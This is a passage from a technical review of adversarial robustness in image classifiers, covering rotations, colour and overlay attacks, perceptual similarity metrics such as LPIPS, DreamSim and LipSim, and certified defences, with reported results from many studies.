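Other definitions from the same year don't require an original image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) count as adversarial any image that people can recognise and the model gets wrong, which includes ordinary test errors. They give the example of an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign with a different font and size instead of putting stickers on an existing one. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) launched an open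 contest based on the same idea, asking defenders to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and withstands such images.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that people should not suspect the image has been altered. This matters to an attacker who has to get past a human guard. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that a system processing millions of images has no such guard, so errors on visibly altered images matter just as much. Borji's view is the relevant one for coverage. A dog with a purple tint looks odd but is still a dog, and a model that responds to meaning should classify it as one.

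The condition O(x*) = O(x) is harder to establish for large changes than for small ones. Researchers have to show people the altered images and ask what they depict, and many studies skip this step.

### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. For their strongest attack, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly every time. For weaker versions, they tried one or ten random combinations.

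| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The column for one random change shows that, even without an attacker, a random tilt and shift reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about a third.

Moving an image pushes part of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained new models on images with a black border, so that nothing was lost. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

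The usual way of attacking a model, following the direction that most increases the error, also worked badly here. It left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 62.7%, while trying everything reduced it to 2.8%. A developer who ran only the usual attack would have thought the model far more stable than it was.

They report no human ratings and rely on the modest limits to keep the images recognisable. That seems safe for a frog or a lorry, but slightly less safe for a slanted handwritten 1 or 7.

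Two measures partly fix this weakness. One is to train new models on the worst of ten random changes to each image. The other is to classify each test image by a vote among a model's predictions for several randomly moved copies of it. Together they raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

### Colour

Hosseini and Poovendran changed only the colours of images. They described each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the brightness of its strongest colour). They shifted the hue of every pixel in an image by the same random amount, and the saturation by another, and left the value unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 shifts per image, beginning with small changes in saturation, and stopped when the model made a mistake. This reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network,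 from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10.

Large hue changes fall far outside the usual balls even for pictures with dull colours. A greyish red pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.48. Turning its hue a third of the way round the colour wheel gives 0.48, 0.60 and 0.48, a greyish green. Two of the values have moved by 0.12, or about 31 steps out of 255, while the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8 steps. If all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image change like this, the ℓ2 distance is about 5.4, roughly eleven times the usual radius of 0.5.

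Hosseini and Poovendran relied on a finding from psychology that people name unfamiliar objects by shape more than by colour or texture, and they did not ask anyone to label the results. Relying on shape is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes are kinds of animals and vehicles, but it would be wrong for a system that reads traffic lights or sorts ripe fruit from unripe. ImageNet has doubtful cases too. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, one attack gives prominent red colouring to a sample photograph from the class "green lizard", and it is debatable whether the result still shows a green lizard.

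Newer models are much more robust to random changes of hue than older ones. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet photographs, each given one random hue shift. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 14.6% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. The figure was 6.3% for the largest SigLIP 2 model, trained on web images and their captions, and 2.1% for DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million curated images without labels.

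These figures don't show how well the newer models would perform against a search. VGG16 also failed on only about 14% of the CIFAR-10 images after the first random hue shift, and repeated attempts lowered its accuracy to 5.7%.

### Overlays

Zimmerli and colleagues also covered photographs with semi-transparent grids of coloured shapes, inspired by the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They checked whether people could still recognise the objects under one of these masks, a seven-by-seven grid of nested hexagons. Six participants labelled 25 photographs at each of four opacities, choosing from ten very different classes with no time limit. The models chose from the same ten classes, on a larger set of photographs.

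| Opacity (out of 255) | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on a similar mask | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

Because people could still name the objects, most of the ordinary ResNet-50's errors at opacity 128 must be sensitivity failures. A norm certificate would not have revealed them. If the mask differs from the photograph by 0.4 in a typical colour value, then even at opacity 64 it changes that value by about 0.1. Over a 224 by 224 photograph, this amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 39, while the proofs in the table of results cover distances only up to 1.0.

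Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people are more robust than the models at every opacity, but their results support this only for the strongest mask. At opacities 64 and 96, the specially trained ResNet-50 did slightly better than people, and DINOv2-B did about as well as people. Human accuracy at each opacity is based on 150 answers, so a score of 93.3% means ten mistakes.

The check also doesn't cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With all 1,000, the same mask at opacity 128 changed 60.2% of DINOv2-B's correct answers to wrong ones, whereas with ten classes the model got only 13.5% of the images wrong. Some of the additional errors are probably confusions between similar breeds, which people might also make through the same mask.

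With 1,000 classes, this mask overturned 18.3% of DINOv2-G's correct answers, 43.1% of the largest SigLIP 2 model's and 91.4% of PaliGemma's. PaliGemma is a vision-language model that can answer questions about pictures, but Zimmerli and colleagues trained a new classification layer on its internal features instead of asking it questions. The 91.4% figure may therefore be weak evidence of what PaliGemma would answer if asked to name the object.

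Across all 36 models and all the changes tested, larger models did better, with an attack success rate about 12.5 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. After controlling for model size, ten times as much training data lowered the rate by only about half a point. The study used no certificates, so models can get better at handling large harmless changes without any formal guarantee. But the changes came from a fixed list, and the study didn't search for the worst one for each photograph.

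### Generated and edited images

Song and colleagues made their images from scratch, using a generative network trained to draw digits of a requested class from a list of random numbers. To attack a classifier, they adjusted those numbers until it misclassified the image while a second classifier, trained together with the generator, still classified it as the requested digit. Five crowd workers then labelled each image, with the option to say that it showed no digit. On real MNIST digits, the workers' majority vote was right 99.6% of the time.

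Song and colleagues' targets included two classifiers with certificates for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, one of them by Wong and Kolter. Changes within that limit could fool Wong and Kolter's classifier on at most 5.8% of digits. For each digit, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images that this classifier got wrong, and the workers saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The other classifier could be fooled on at most 35.0% of digits by changes within the limit, and the workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made to fool it.

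The two figures the paper compares, 88.8% and 5.8%, measure different things. The 5.8% is the certificate's upper limit on the share of digits an attacker can exploit. The 88.8% is the share of misclassified images that crowd workers judged to show the intended digit, and it doesn't account for how hard those images were to find. The experiment does show that a classifier with strong certificates can misclassify thousands of legible digits. As Song and colleagues note, this does not break the certificates, because the images are not small alterations of anything in the dataset.

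More recent attacks edit photographs with diffusion models. Fazlija and colleagues tested three of these attacks and three colour attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. They used 2,966 hand-picked photographs that the model had classified correctly. The diffusion attacks fooled it on 8%, 43% and 45% of the photographs, and the colour attacks on 14%, 31% and 92%. The colour attack that reached only 14% was Hosseini and Poovendran's method, which had been far more effective on the small CIFAR-10 images.

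Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate real and altered photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". For every attack, the altered photographs scored at least 1.1 points lower on average, although earlier papers had described such changes as imperceptible. The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for human raters, but it flagged only 29% of the images from the subtlest attack.

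But nobody asked the participants what the photographs showed. Fazlija and colleagues' definition first requires that the label stay the same, and the experiment tested only the condition about noticing. This gap matters most for ACA, the diffusion attack that succeeded on 43% of the photographs, because they report that its images only vaguely resemble the originals and tend to show the main object in an abstract way. People, like the model, may therefore fail to recognise what some of the successful images show.

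### The case for norm balls

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness within norm balls is still worth certifying, mainly because it is a minimum requirement for using a model safely where security is critical. If a change that people can't see can flip the model's answer, the model is unsafe however well it handles tilted or recoloured pictures.

A program can also check whether a picture lies in a norm ball, but nobody can write down the set of all pictures with the same meaning as a given one. A second model could judge whether two pictures are similar, but an attacker might then fool both models at once.

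They also argue that adversarial noise means nothing to a person. If it changes the model's answer, the model must be relying on something other than the object, as a classifier does when it recognises dogs by the tennis balls beside them. They therefore consider robustness necessary for what they call conceptual soundness, which means using features that people would accept as reasons for the answer.

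Finally, Mangal and colleagues describe norm robustness as the bedrock of robustness to other changes. This can mean that the methods carry over. For example, techniques for norm balls can be adapted to image rotations because the angle of rotation lies in an interval, even though the rotated images don't form a ball in pixel space. It can also mean that the robustness itself carries over. They cite studies that found that models trained to withstand small pixel changes are also more robust to other kinds of change.

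Being constant on a ball is a minimum requirement for a semantically invariant model, provided that the ball is valid, meaning that every image in it has the same meaning as its centre. Meeting this requirement isn't sufficient for semantic invariance, because a model can be constant on every valid ball and still fail when the camera tilts.

The argument has to show that the input changes preserve the true label. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, but their theorem assumes that the true label never changes within that radius, which is false for some of the usual CIFAR-10 balls.

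### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

Engstrom and colleagues tested both ordinary networks and networks adversarially trained in an ℓ∞ ball, as did Hosseini and Poovendran. The last row of the table comes from Hosseini and Poovendran, whose two networks differed in architecture as well as training.

| Test | Ordinary model | ℓ∞-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.3% | 98.7% |
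| MNIST, worst shift | 89.8% | 34.1% |
| MNIST, worst rotation | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| MNIST, worst shift and rotation together | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, one random shift and rotation | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, worst shift and rotation together | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst colour shift | 5.7% | 8.4% |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained model was much worse than the ordinary one when digits were shifted, and no better when they were rotated. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better in the worst case, but an accuracy of 6% or 8% is too low to be useful. Under one random change, it kept about 73% of its original accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary model, but it still got fewer images right because its original accuracy was lower. Engstrom and colleagues also combined ℓ∞ attacks with rotations and shifts and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added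 up, as one would expect if the two weaknesses were separate.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared more kinds of change on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 models against five attacks, each at several strengths, and tested every model against all of them. Three attacks limited the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the pixel changes, where ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. A fourth limited the change in the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store an image. The fifth, elastic deformation, moved pixels by amounts that varied smoothly across the picture, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched.

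Some robustness carried over to attacks not used in training. ℓ2-trained models were slightly worse than ℓ∞-trained ones against ℓ∞ attacks, but better against all the others, including elastic deformation. So the choice of norm affects how well a model withstands changes outside the norm ball it was trained on, and the popular ℓ∞ norm was not the best choice.

Training against strong elastic deformation lowered accuracy against all four other attacks. Kang and colleagues checked that this did not depend on the strength chosen for each attack. They were less sure that their elastic attack found the worst deformations, so all the models' true accuracy against elastic deformation may be lower than measured.

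The same five researchers later built a larger set of attacks for ImageNet, including four new ones. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), they found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training.

The overlay experiments suggest that robustness carries over best between changes that resemble each other. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on masks with particular shapes and colours. The models also performed well on masks of other shapes and sizes, and on one rotated by 45 degrees. On masks with five or twenty sides, fewer than 16% of their correct answers changed, compared with 39% and 47% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A new colour scheme made all of these models less robust, but it affected those trained on two colour schemes less than the one trained on only one.

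Mangal and colleagues are right that norm robustness can improve other kinds of robustness, but it does not do so reliably. The gains against rotation and recolouring were small or absent, and training did serious harm on shifted digits. These experiments used adversarial training, not certified models, and most are from 2019 or earlier. Anyone who wants to claim that a certified model also tolerates rotation has to test that model on rotated images.

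### When nobody controls the pixels

The norm-ball setting assumes an attacker who can set every pixel value in the image. Mangal and colleagues mention this as a common objection, but the assumption is sometimes realistic. A person who uploads a picture to a content filter or a face-verification service can choose the whole file, so if the service's model fails inside a valid ball, someone can exploit that weakness in practice.

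An attacker who can't get into a car's electronics has to change something in the scene its camera sees. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to a car. These are security failures, but the changes to the image are not small. Glasses that cover 1,000 pixels of a photograph and change every colour value there by half the brightness range move the image an ℓ2 distance of about 27, so a certificate of radius 1.0 doesn't protect against them.

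Random sensor noise stays inside the ball, but noise of that size seldom causes errors. A model in such a car could have adversarial examples around every image and never receive one. Semantic invariance concerns all inputs, so it still requires the model's output to be constant on the ball, but the model can be right about the images the camera delivers without meeting that requirement.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. A developer who is sure that nobody can alter the pixels may prefer a more accurate, less robust model and work on handling tilt, glare and partly hidden objects instead. Borji would agree, since he thinks that errors under visible changes are probably more common than errors under invisible ones. He proposes plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change, from zero up to the point where people fail too. Tests with norm balls cover only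 the smallest changes in that range.

Mangal and colleagues give one reason for caring about norm robustness that applies even without an attacker. They cite work on vision-based control systems in which models tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust, and greater accuracy allowed stronger proofs that the whole system was safe. A car could therefore treat a failed certification as a warning and slow down. This would be a sensible use of certificates, as long as someone remeasured the link between robustness and accuracy for each new camera and road.

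## Measuring distance as people perceive it

Pixel distances cause problems with both validity and coverage, as the grey image showed. A distance that matched human perception might solve both problems, because its ball would contain the harmless changes and leave out the meaningful ones. Researchers have built such distances, called perceptual metrics, and proved certificates under them. But the best of these metrics are neural networks, so they can have adversarial examples of their own.

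### Where pixel norms and people disagree

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small Lp distance between two images is necessary for them to look similar, and whether it is sufficient. Earlier work on rotations had shown that it isn't necessary. A slightly rotated CIFAR-10 image can look much like the original even though the ℓ2 distance between them is about 16, out of a possible 55.

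To test whether a small norm is enough for an altered image to look like the original, the researchers recruited 399 people online, who each chose one of ten labels for 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a network while still looking like the original, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. One of the researchers edited the misleading digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, a program altered the images using SSIM (structural similarity), a formula that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. The program kept SSIM high for the second group's images and low for the third group's.

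| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label. They show that two images at the same distance from an original can look very different to people. People were confident about the misleading digits (4.19 on average on a five-point scale), so they clearly saw other digits. Their confidence averaged only about 3 for the misleading CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that many of these had become hard to read. The distance limits for CIFAR-10 were also large, at twelve times the usual ℓ2 radius and about three times the usual ℓ∞ radius. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might be sufficient.

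A different norm might match perception better. The ℓp norm raises the size of every change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root, so each value of p gives a different measure. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to test all of them at once. If two alterations change equally many colour values by the same amount, every ℓp norm gives them the same size, so if any of these norms matched perception, people would begin to notice both at the same point.

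In one experiment, people viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and increased an alteration step by step until they could just see it. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. When the alteration affected 288 red values scattered over the cat photograph, the median participant noticed it at 62 steps out of 255, compared with 37 when it affected 288 red values around the cat's eyes. With the panda, people noticed a change to a central square at 6 steps but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, probably because the square had a visible edge. The change to the whole picture is not the smaller of the two under any norm.

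The ℓ3 norm came closest to people's judgments, though a good deal of variation remained. SSIM and distances between the internal features of the Inception V3 network did worse. People noticed scattered red dots on the macaw at a median feature distance of 1.8, but an adversarial change only at 13.6. Sen and colleagues had designed the adversarial change to fool Inception V3, so it altered the network's features a lot before people noticed a difference.

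### How LPIPS works

The best-known learned metric is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) built it from existing networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet. They also collected 484,000 human judgments. For most of them, people saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original.

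To compare two images x and x₀, LPIPS runs both through the network and reads out the features at several layers. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one for each pattern the layer detects. LPIPS divides each list by its length, so that only the proportions count. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages over positions and adds up the layers:

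d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

Here ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the rescaled lists for the two images at one position of layer l, the inner sum runs over all Hₗ × Wₗ positions, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose a layer has two features, with values (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the other. Both lists have Euclidean length 5, so dividing by it gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each entry. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 to the inner sum.

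The weights come from the human choices. A small extra network receives the distances from the original to the two distorted patches and predicts which patch people picked. Training adjusts the weights to improve that prediction, while the image network stays fixed.

Zhang and colleagues scored each metric by the share of people who agreed with its choice. People disagree with each other fairly often, so a typical person scores only 73.9%. AlexNet's features scored 68.9% before any fitting, compared with 63.2% for the ℓ2 norm and 63.1% for SSIM. Fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing programs. Most of the improvement over ℓ2 therefore came from features a network had learned for other purposes.

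Later metrics use other features. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) compares metrics including DISTS, which adds a measure of texture, and PIM, which learns from neighbouring video frames. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three large image models and measures the angle between the resulting vectors. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a set of human choices between larger synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, shape and number of objects. Croce and colleagues report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that DreamSim makes the same choice as people 96.2% of the time on NIGHTS. It scores 73.1% on the 2018 patches, so much of the difference between its NIGHTS score and the earlier figures is due to NIGHTS being an easier test.

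### A certificate measured in LPIPS

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) presented what they believe are the first certificates under LPIPS. Their classifier stores prototypes, which are learned points in the feature space, each assigned to a class. It gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let a be the distance from the image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If somebody alters the image by a distance of r, the first distance grows to at most a + r and the second shrinks to at least b − r. The answer stays the same as long as a + r is less than b − r, so the certified radius is

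r = (b − a) / 2.

With a = 0.4 and b = 1.0, the radius is 0.3.

LPIPS as defined above doesn't obey the triangle inequality, because it adds up squares. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the two shorter squared distances add up to 2. Voráček and Hein therefore take the square root, which turns LPIPS into ordinary straight-line distance between two long feature vectors. They also leave out the weights to allow a direct comparison with earlier work, so their version of LPIPS measures distance between AlexNet features without being fitted to human choices.

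Straight-line distance also allows a larger radius. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat boundary, and the image's distance from it is (b² − a²) / 2D, where D is the distance between the prototypes. If D is 1.0 in the example, the radius rises from 0.3 to 0.42. The certifier can increase the radius further by ignoring feature vectors that no image could produce, such as those with negative entries.

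On CIFAR-10, this classifier correctly classified 80.3% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. An attack limited by LPIPS distance reduced its accuracy to 70.3%. By this measure, it was much more robust than a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained against such attacks, whose accuracy fell from 71.6% on unaltered images to 9.8% under attack.

Voráček and Hein also tested the certified classifier with ordinary pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 49% under ℓ∞ changes of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. These results are consistent with the certificates, but they show how little the certified balls contain. The classifier had certified correct answers for 40.5% of images, yet it classified only about 23% correctly after changes of 2/255. For many certified images, changes that small were enough to leave the ball. The metric is supposed to follow human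 perception, but it placed nearly identical pictures far apart, so the balls poorly covered the small pixel changes that norm certificates handle well.

### Bounding the metric itself

One remedy for a metric that can jump when a few pixels change slightly is to build one that provably can't. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) did this in *LipSim* with a Lipschitz network of the kind described earlier, whose output never changes more than its input does. They trained it to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs and then tuned it on human choices from NIGHTS.

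LipSim gives every image x an embedding f(x) of length 1 and defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For vectors of length 1, that cosine is the inner product, so altering x₁ by δ changes its distance to x₂ by

|⟨f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)‖ · ‖f(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The last step holds because f(x₂) has length 1 and the network's output never changes by a larger ℓ2 distance than its input. An attacker who changes an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 can therefore change its LipSim distance to any other image by at most 0.1.

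The same reasoning yields a certificate for choices between two images. Suppose LipSim puts a reference image at a distance of 0.30 from one candidate and 0.42 from the other, and the two candidates' embeddings are 0.6 apart. The certified radius is the difference between the first two distances divided by the distance between the candidates' embeddings, or (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.2. No change to the reference image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 can reverse the choice.

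The next table gives the share of choices on which LipSim agrees with people, and the share for which that agreement provably holds under every change up to the stated ℓ2 radius. The margin is a training setting, and a larger margin trains the network to favor one option over the other by a larger amount.

| Margin | Unaltered | Proved at 0.14 | Proved at 0.28 | Proved at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
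| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

These radii are small, with even the largest less than half the 1.0 of the ImageNet proofs in the table of results.

The guarantee also depends on the ℓ2 norm, and the reason for looking at perceptual metrics was that this norm disagrees with human judgment. For embeddings of length 1, LipSim's distance equals half the squared straight-line distance between them. In the grey image, erasing a speck with a brightness of 0.1 instead of 0.25 takes an ℓ2 change of 0.4, so LipSim can't place the pictures with and without the speck more than 0.08 apart, on a scale that runs to 2. If the task is to find specks, LipSim must therefore assign a small distance to a change that alters the label. For the one-pixel shift of the edge, which has an ℓ2 size of 5.66, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest distance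 LipSim can give. Provable stability prevents a metric from exaggerating tiny pixel changes, but it doesn't ensure that the metric responds to the changes that matter.

### A second model to trust

A certificate under LPIPS proves that the classifier's output is constant over all images whose AlexNet features lie within the radius. To conclude that the classifier is right about all of them, we must also know that none has a different true label. That is a claim about how AlexNet behaves on its worst input, and people wanted certificates to prove this kind of claim about neural networks.

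A metric can fail by exaggerating a harmless change, which reduces coverage, or by missing a meaningful one, which makes the ball invalid. Most published attacks on metrics try to cause exaggeration. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) began with 12,227 sets of three patches from the 2018 data for which all the raters had agreed on the closer version. They altered that version slightly until the metric rated the other one as closer. Every metric they tested was vulnerable, including LPIPS and traditional formulas. Changing a single pixel was sometimes enough, and alterations designed against LPIPS often worked against other metrics too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) demonstrates the same weakness with changes of at most 0.05 in ℓ∞ and presents a version of LPIPS trained to resist them.

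Ghazanfari and colleagues used such an attack on DreamSim with 500 photographs. Changes with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 raised the average distance between a photograph and its altered copy to about 0.6, which they consider large for this metric. The next table, with figures from Croce and colleagues, gives the share of NIGHTS choices on which each metric still agreed with people after an attack on the reference image.

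| Metric | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

The robust CLIP metric, from 2025, uses the embeddings of an adversarially trained CLIP model. It does far better than the others under attack and loses little agreement with people on unattacked images, but its robustness has not been proven. Its robustness also depends on the test. On the 2018 patches, the same attacks reduced its score from 74.7% to 29.2% and 20.0%.

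The opposite failure, in which a metric misses a meaningful change, matters more for validity. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its CLIP embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as a photograph's. With ordinary CLIP, the result was meaningless noise that still scored as very similar to the photograph, so a ball around the photograph under this metric would contain that noise. With robust CLIP, the same procedure produced a recognisable version of the photograph.

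They also tested a content filter that compares each new picture with 1,500 labelled ones and copies the label of the most similar. With DreamSim as the metric, the filter recognised 95.6% of pornographic pictures. After an attack that changed the pictures by up to 8/255, it recognised 5.4% and labelled 84.0% as safe. With robust CLIP, the filter recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after it.

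This filter works much like Voráček and Hein's classifier, in that the metric determines the label. If an image of a lorry has features close to the "frog" prototypes, the classifier labels it a frog and the metric places it near real frogs. The certificate can't reveal the mistake, because the classifier and the ball rely on the same features.

### Is short range enough?

A defender of perceptual certificates can reply that the metric doesn't have to be right about everything. As with pixel norms, a misaligned distance can still give a valid ball if the radius is small enough, so it doesn't matter whether the metric places a cat nearer to a lion or to a lorry.

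The reply is right about what validity requires, but the proofs described here don't establish it. A valid ball needs a lower limit on the metric, meaning that any image with a different true label must be at least r from the ball's center. The Lipschitz proof gives an upper limit, which guarantees that small pixel changes produce small distances but not that changes of meaning produce large ones. A proof about the network alone can't establish the lower limit, because that limit depends on the true labels.

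The noise image made with ordinary CLIP shows that a metric can fail even at small distances from the original. Robust CLIP may do better, but checking this would require searching its balls for images that people label differently, as researchers did with the digits.

Combining metrics doesn't remove the difficulty. As Sharif and colleagues point out, if two images count as similar only when they are close under both metrics, the combination excludes every harmless change that either metric scores as too large. If being close under one metric is enough, the combination admits every meaningful change that either metric scores as small. A developer can trade coverage against validity this way, but still needs to know each metric's worst errors.

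### Average agreement and the worst image

A metric can agree closely with human ratings and still define a ball that contains images with different true labels. The ratings come from a sample of distortions, but a certificate covers every image in the ball. DreamSim's agreement with human ratings fell from 96.2% to 0.5% when an attacker chose the changes. If one image in a billion within a ball had a different true label, the ball would be invalid, but thousands of random comparisons would almost certainly miss that image. An attacker following the metric's gradients might find it quickly.

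The raters also judged only which of two pictures looked closer to a third, not what any of them showed. Many people might reasonably find the picture with the speck more similar to a clean copy without it than to a noisy copy that keeps it. A metric that matched such choices perfectly would then assign a smaller distance to removing the speck, which changes the label, than to adding harmless noise. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to reduce the influence of meaning on the ratings. They also note that similarity depends on what people attend to, since a red circle resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape.

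A metric's individual scores can be far off even when it matches human judgment well on average. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) compared LPIPS with crowd workers in judging whether images that a network represents alike also look alike to people. Both ranked the networks in similar order, which the paper takes as evidence that LPIPS is a reliable proxy. But for an adversarially trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the score was 38.8% with people as judges and 4.0% with LPIPS. A metric with errors that large can still help a developer choose between two networks, but it is a poor basis for deciding how far a ball can extend before the label changes.

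## Certificates for named transformations and for natural variation

If a developer can't trust any distance to separate harmless changes from meaningful ones, they can choose the certified set directly. They can name a change, such as rotation by up to 30 degrees, and certify the model on every image that change produces, or they can use data to determine which changes are natural. Either set can include images far outside the usual norm balls.

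### Smoothing over brightness

Write φ(x, α) for the image x after a transformation of strength α, such as a rotation by α degrees. A transformation certificate proves that

F(φ(x, α)) = F(x) for every α in a stated range.

Since only α varies, the certified set is a thin curve of images, and its ends can be very far from x.

In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) prove such statements by applying the random noise to α. To certify brightness, their classifier adds a different random constant to all the pixels in each of many copies of the image, then takes a majority vote. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, so brightening the image by b only shifts the bell curve of random constants by b. The usual smoothing argument then applies, with brightness in place of distance. If σ = 0.2 and the lower bound on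 the vote is 0.99, no brightness change of up to 0.2 × 2.326 = 0.465 can alter the answer. On the grey image used earlier, a change of 0.465 is an ℓ2 distance of 14.9, whereas the ordinary smoothing certificate reached 1.163.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other strength. Contrast changes and Gaussian blur are resolvable, and so are sideways shifts if a mirror image of the picture fills the gap at the edge. Shifts that leave a black border aren't resolvable, but a program can try them all because there are only finitely many.

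The brightness formula has no upper limit, so a pixel of 0.9 brightened by 0.3 becomes 1.2. An ordinary image file would store 1.0, and darkening that by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Capping therefore breaks the rule the proof depends on, and the certificate strictly covers only uncapped images.

### Why rotation is harder

When a program rotates an image, most of the new pixels fall between old ones. The program usually fills them in by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. Rotating by 15 degrees twice averages the pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30 degrees. If an attacker submits a rotated image and the classifier votes over random rotations of it, every copy has been interpolated twice, so the vote on the original image doesn't determine the vote on these copies.

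In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) smooth over the rotation angle and bound the interpolation error separately. The guarantee is heuristic, holds for a distribution of images, or holds for the individual image, depending on how they obtain that bound.

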